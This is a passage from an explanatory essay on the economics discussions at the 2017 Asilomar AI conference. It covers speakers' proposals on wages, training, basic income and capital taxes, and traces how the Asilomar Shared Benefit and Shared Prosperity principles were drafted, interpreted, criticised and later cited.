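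Stevenson compares AI with Britain between about 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose while real wages stagnated or barely grew, and labor's share of income fell. Wages eventually caught up, but a typical worker born at the start of the period did not live to benefit much. If AI follows the same path, wages could rise in the long run and everyone now working could still do badly.

### What each speaker proposed

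Sachs wanted to tax capital owners and spend the money on young people, through free tuition for skill training and tax credits for lower-wage workers. The model's results support the transfer, but partly because of the assumption that people save the same fraction of their income whatever return they expect, so a tax on capital income does not discourage saving. The model also has no foreign countries where investors could move their money. A real tax would probably reduce investment, though the losses would have to be large to cancel a gain like the one in the example.

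According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary, McAfee proposed education reform, less regulation and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of Americans in low-wage work. He also wanted more entrepreneurship and research, to create new sources of growth. Apart from the tax credit, these proposals were mostly meant to create more and better jobs, which fits his belief that the loss of middle-wage jobs could be reversed. But if Brynjolfsson's "hard truth" is right, faster growth alone will not benefit most people.

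Sachs and McAfee agreed on wage credits. A credit of 20 would restore the income of a worker whose wage had fallen from 100 to 80. Wage credits would do nothing for someone with no job, so they suit an economy with plenty of badly paid work better than one with too few jobs.

Brynjolfsson offered his 17 options as "design parameters" for mindful optimists. They include universal basic income, the Earned Income Tax Credit, the minimum wage, education, competition policy, and taxes on income, wealth and property. Many are topics rather than specific proposals. "Intellectual property protection", for instance, could mean more protection or less, and Benzell and colleagues found that limiting intellectual property rights can make matters worse, as can restricting the supply of labor.

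One of the less familiar options is "distributed capital (robot) ownership", under which ordinary people would own part of the machines. This addresses Sachs's 2050 scenario more directly than training or wage credits do, because a shareholder receives dividends even if her labor and education are worth little. A government that gave shares to people without savings would still need to raise the money to buy them, perhaps through a tax like Sachs's.

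### Would training still pay?

Sachs wanted to pay for training, but he also thought AI might reduce the value of human capital. Training is worthwhile if the extra pay it brings exceeds what the same money would have earned as ordinary capital. AI could raise the return on capital and lower graduates' pay, and both changes would weaken the case for training. Free tuition helps students, but it does not replace the wages they give up while they study.

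His 2019 paper simulates two cases. When machines replace only low-skilled workers, the pay gap widens, more people get degrees, and the gap narrows again. When machines also replace workers with bachelor's degrees, people go on to advanced degrees, and the middle group disappears. In both cases workers become more educated while the labor share falls markedly. So training can help people avoid being replaced by machines, but it does not stop income from moving to capital owners. The simulations also overstate how much training helps, because they assume that anyone can complete any degree. Sachs acknowledged that not all students have the aptitude.

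Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, had a similar doubt at Asilomar. He found many participants, including top economists, enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers in West Virginia to code. He wanted to ask how people would learn computer science when 30 to 50 percent of children fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the statistic. He did not dismiss the idea, because he had read of a program that turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers and saw no reason why mining areas should lack potential programmers. But such a program can succeed with the people it selects without being a solution for most displaced workers.

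Alexander questioned whether truck drivers could learn to program. Now that AI writes much of the code, it is also unclear whether employers would hire those who did. A retrained driver would be looking for a junior job, and employers have cut back on hiring young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Sachs expected something like this in 2019, when he named code writing among the tasks that machines might soon do very well. He predicted that the inventors of very smart machines would "eventually put themselves out of business" or at least sharply reduce their own wages. Programming skills may still be useful to someone who combines them with knowledge of another trade, but retraining as a programmer is no longer a safe plan for millions of people.

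### The argument over basic income

A universal basic income avoids the problem with training because it does not depend on anyone's skills. McAfee told Metz it would make matters worse by removing the incentive for entrepreneurship and other activity that could create new jobs. Metz described the policy as a payment to "anyone left out of the workforce", and McAfee's objection is much stronger against that version. People who would lose the payment if they earned money have a reason not to work. With a universal payment, they would keep the money, and an entrepreneur would have something to live on if the business failed. The main threat to incentives would then be the taxes needed to fund it. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other programs.

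Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on different grounds. He told Metz that a basic income "doesn't give people dignity or protect them from boredom and vice". Stevenson's evidence supports part of this. Across countries, life satisfaction rises with income, but sense of purpose does not. In a Japanese survey, purpose was tied much more closely to volunteering and community life than to income. But she also cites research in which lower-income workers reported more meaning and purpose after they retired. Etzioni's objection depends on the lost job having provided dignity and purpose, which is more likely for an AI researcher than for someone in a tedious, badly paid job.

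## How are the sessions connected with the principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity?

The economics sessions and the two principles came from the same organizers and agenda, but there is no evidence that the talks produced the principles. The institute had a draft list before the Asilomar talks began, and five technology companies had published most of the wording of the Shared Benefit Principle three months earlier. Probably one reason so many people could support the principles is that they leave out the remedies on which Sachs and McAfee differed.

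### Who gets the technology and who gets the money

The Shared Benefit Principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concerns who can use AI and what power it gives them: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The next principle, Shared Prosperity, concerns who receives the wealth that AI creates: "The economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly ..."

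A society could achieve shared benefit without shared prosperity, or the reverse. If a company offered everyone in the world a free AI doctor and a handful of shareholders kept all the advertising profit, billions of people would benefit from the technology but few would share the wealth. If a government let only a few firms use advanced AI, taxed them heavily and paid every citizen a dividend, citizens would share the wealth but gain no power, and they would depend on whoever controlled the machines and the payments. Anca Dragan raised this problem when Conn (2017) asked researchers about shared prosperity for *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*: "If all the resources are automated, then who actually controls the automation?"

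The principles also differ in how many people they cover. The Shared Benefit Principle's "as many people as possible" allows for some people to miss out, while the Shared Prosperity Principle covers "all of humanity." The latter doesn't require equal shares, though, so a very lopsided division could satisfy it as long as everyone got something worthwhile.

A third principle, Research Funding, is the most closely connected to the economics session. It calls for investment in AI to come with funding for research on beneficial uses. One of its four example questions is "How can we grow our prosperity through automation while maintaining people's resources and purpose?" The session's question was the same up to the word "automation", but then used "income" instead of "resources". Resources could include savings, shares or public services as well as income, though the change may be only stylistic.

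The match is weak evidence of the session's influence, because questions from two other sessions in Conn's conference program also reappear in the Research Funding Principle with small changes. The question for Saturday's session on human-level AI was how to build systems that do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked, and the question for Sunday's session on law was how legal systems could keep pace with AI. The organizers probably drew on the same list of questions for the program and the principle, since it is unlikely that three separate groups of speakers each got their session's question adopted.

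### The drafting and the 90 percent vote

The Future of Life Institute made its draft list from overlaps among the views in earlier reports, and revised it heavily after surveying the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list. They added several new principles, improved others, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organizers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported.

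Given this timetable, the talks could have influenced the principles. Brynjolfsson's keynote came before Friday's breakout sessions, and Sachs and McAfee spoke the day before Saturday's. Someone impressed by Sachs on Friday could have argued for stronger wording on Saturday. But the institute does not identify in its account which principles the groups added or rewrote, so readers cannot use it to trace a phrase to a talk. Brynjolfsson could also have influenced the draft as a member of the organizing committee.

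The first of the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* is a more likely source for the Shared Benefit Principle than any talk at the conference. In it, the members promise to try to make AI "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership in September 2016 to develop good practice in the field. The wording is older than the conference, because the blog New Savanna (2016) reproduced part of a *New York Times* report of 28 September that quotes the same sentence.

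The organizers knew about the Partnership. The institute published Conn (2016), *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, the day after the *Times* report. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the Partnership's two chairs, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, another of its leaders, were both on Asilomar's organizing committee. The drafters most likely borrowed the sentence, although the institute's account gives no source for any principle.

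If they did borrow it, they made an important change by replacing the companies' "We will seek to ensure" with "should". The companies' wording is a weak promise, but it identifies who is making it, whereas the Asilomar version doesn't assign the task to anyone. No earlier text is as close to the Shared Prosperity Principle, which also doesn't specify who should do the sharing.

### How signatories and other interviewees read them

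Yoshua Bengio connected the economics with safety, the conference's other main subject. He thought people in a violent and unequal society were much more likely to misuse AI or use it irresponsibly, and concluded that "Making AI beneficial for all is very central to the safety question." On this view, even someone who worries only about catastrophes has a reason to support redistribution. Bengio gave no evidence for the link. One danger he mentioned was that people would use AI maliciously for personal gain, but this applies to the rich as well as the poor, and the rich can afford more AI.

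Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, gave the boldest reading of the Shared Benefit Principle. He told Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, that some person, company or nation would get advanced AI first, and that the principle's message to the winner is "It's not yours." Timing matters to his argument because everyone has some reason to agree to share while nobody knows who will win, much as people might agree to split a lottery prize before the draw. But the winner has much less reason to keep the agreement afterwards.

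Greene's reading also goes further than the text. A company could own its AI outright, sell it cheaply to billions of people, and claim to have benefited and empowered as many people as possible. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, saw this gap and worried that under the principle, people would get only the benefit they could afford. He wanted it to say that it applied regardless of wealth or GDP. The AI researcher Susan Craw read the principle more loosely, as applying to AI technologies taken together. Her reading is sensible because a tool for diagnosing a rare disease helps few people but is still worth building.

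Patrick Lin objected to the phrase "as many people as possible" in the shared benefit principle. He took it to imply consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone decide what is right, which could justify severely harming a small group if the harm made the wider community happier. The objection is strongest if the principle is read alone. Another of the 23 Asilomar principles requires AI to be compatible with human dignity and rights, so a signatory could support wide benefits without accepting every means of achieving them. A more practical problem with counting people is that a trivial convenience for five billion could score higher than a large improvement in the lives of the poorest billion.

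Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, agreed with the Shared Prosperity Principle but wanted to rephrase it so that AI's prosperity "should be available as an opportunity to the broadest population". The change is significant because someone can have an opportunity without sharing in any prosperity, like a truck driver who gets free programming lessons and then finds no work. Banavar's version suits someone who wants to rely on training, while the adopted version leaves more room for transfers such as Sachs's. Rossi, Banavar's colleague, also connected the principle with education and retraining.

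Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as given that all physical and mental jobs would disappear, so he did not expect opportunity to be enough. He called shared prosperity "the only chance we have to be provided for". He also argued for sharing early, because death is one of the ways wealth and power change hands, and if AI helps the rich live much longer, they could hold on to both for longer.

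Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought rising inequality was fracturing societies but did not consider it "particular to AI". He said much the same of most technologies, though AI would amplify the trend if it took people's jobs and left the wealth with the owners of robots. If Walsh is right, the principle is a view about how to divide income in general, and governments could act on it through ordinary taxes and benefits without first working out which gains came from AI.

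Dan Weld of the University of Washington said that many of the principles applied equally to "biotech or big data or pesticides". But in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* he made an exception for jobs, where he thought AI might increase income disparity more than other recent technologies had. He was much more worried about job loss, and the need for guaranteed health care, education and basic income, than about superintelligence. He was "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because the list of 23 principles did not show which ones mattered most. The list does not rank Shared Prosperity against the principles about superintelligence, so readers cannot tell from a signature which problem the signatory would tackle first.

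### Are they platitudes?

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes", such as the idea that AI's benefits should go to everybody, and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. Andrew Maynard, who also attended, came to a similar view. In their *Guardian* article *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) welcomed the commitment to shared prosperity but called the list "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie".

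The Shared Prosperity Principle is not entirely a platitude, because someone could reasonably disagree with it. Hardly anyone would argue that AI should benefit as few people as possible, but a person could believe that AI's profits belong to those who built or financed it, and that these people owe others nothing beyond the taxes they already pay. The principle conflicts with that belief, at least where existing taxes leave the gains in few hands. However, it doesn't specify how much sharing would be enough or who should pay, and it mentions no tax, transfer or owner.

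The voting rule made this kind of vagueness likely. With a 90 percent threshold, 11 opponents in a room of 100 could block a proposal. Sachs wanted to tax capital owners, while McAfee put more weight on entrepreneurship and lighter regulation. A principle that mentioned a capital tax would have needed support from nearly everyone who sided with McAfee, but both camps could vote for "shared broadly". Alexander heard that some tables "did everything short of come to blows", so the high level of agreement at the end was probably due in large part to the wording.

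Weld complained that the principle against an arms race had no "operational form", because each country could blame the other for racing. His complaint applies equally to the Shared Prosperity principle, since an AI company can say redistribution is the government's job, and a government can say it cannot tax a company based abroad.

Academic critics were more concerned about who would decide the details. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) found many undefined terms and asked who had the right to define them. They warned that without socio-economic analysis, a few people might determine everyone's future. Blue and Hogan (2024) objected in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Shared Benefit Principle does not indicate how its benefits would come about "in an inequitable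 world". They also argued that the invitation-only meeting gave the public no say and strengthened industry's control of the rules.

Blue and Hogan overstate how closed the meeting was. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those absent from the conference, but Conn's caption to the group photograph includes her name. Their point about the public is still sound, because a few critics in the room are no substitute for the workers whose jobs were under discussion. Their own proposal, to move AI's profits from private interests to "public commons", at least identifies who would pay.

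The principles' defenders replied that a short list was only meant to start a discussion. Walsh called it "a work in progress". The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* collects articles and 15 interviews that followed. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organizers, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the call for beneficial AI "in many ways", as long as developers thought about the consequences of what they built. Lin argued that norms can work without legal penalties, and gave the example of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which he said the United States followed without signing it.

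The comparison with landmines is weaker for shared prosperity, because observers can tell when an army lays mines, but nobody can say at what point a company has failed to share broadly. The defence that the list was a first draft is also less convincing because no second draft followed. Gizmodo noted at the time that the principles had no provision for updates, and California legislators were still quoting the same text six years later.

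### Later uses

California gave the principles their clearest official endorsement. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reported that the State Senate had unanimously passed a resolution supporting all 23, and LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records the resolution's completion on 7 September. In 2023 the State Assembly approved a nearly identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), by 74 votes to none, but it failed in a Senate committee.

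These votes committed legislators to little. Both resolutions supported the principles only as "guiding values", and the Assembly committee classed the 2023 resolution as having no fiscal effect, whereas a serious attempt to share AI's wealth would have a large one. In its analysis, the committee also told legislators that the principles put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 principles mentions profits.

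Bartosch and colleagues counted the University of Montreal's work on its own principles for responsible AI, which began in 2017, among the early effects of Asilomar, but did not explain how Asilomar had led to it. The Future of Life Institute cited the Asilomar list in its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to Blue and Hogan, the letter singled out the principle on planning for advanced AI with enough care and resources, rather than either of the principles about sharing. In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it would be safe, but the statement set no condition on how to divide the gains.

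The Partnership on AI made the most detailed attempt to put shared prosperity into practice. Its *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* describes a steering committee set up in 2020 and guidelines for companies that followed in 2023. The name resembles that of the Asilomar principle, but the description does not mention Asilomar. It does cite a 2011 book by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who both spoke at the 2017 conference, for the claim that shared prosperity is not guaranteed and is unlikely to happen by itself.

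The initiative covers several things the principles left out. It holds AI companies responsible for the economic effects of what they build, and asks what a company committed to shared prosperity would do differently and how it could measure its progress. Its committee included Acemoglu, staff from OpenAI and DeepMind, and an adviser to the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions.

The Partnership also favors a different remedy from Sachs's. It doubts that worldwide taxes and transfers large enough to fund a basic income are feasible, or that more education alone would reverse the losses of less educated workers. It therefore wants companies to design AI that makes these workers more productive, so that they earn more. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Partnership appeals partly to companies' self-interest, arguing that responsible firms will find it easier to recruit staff,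 satisfy investors and prepare for future regulation. These incentives are likely to be weakest where companies profit most from replacing workers.
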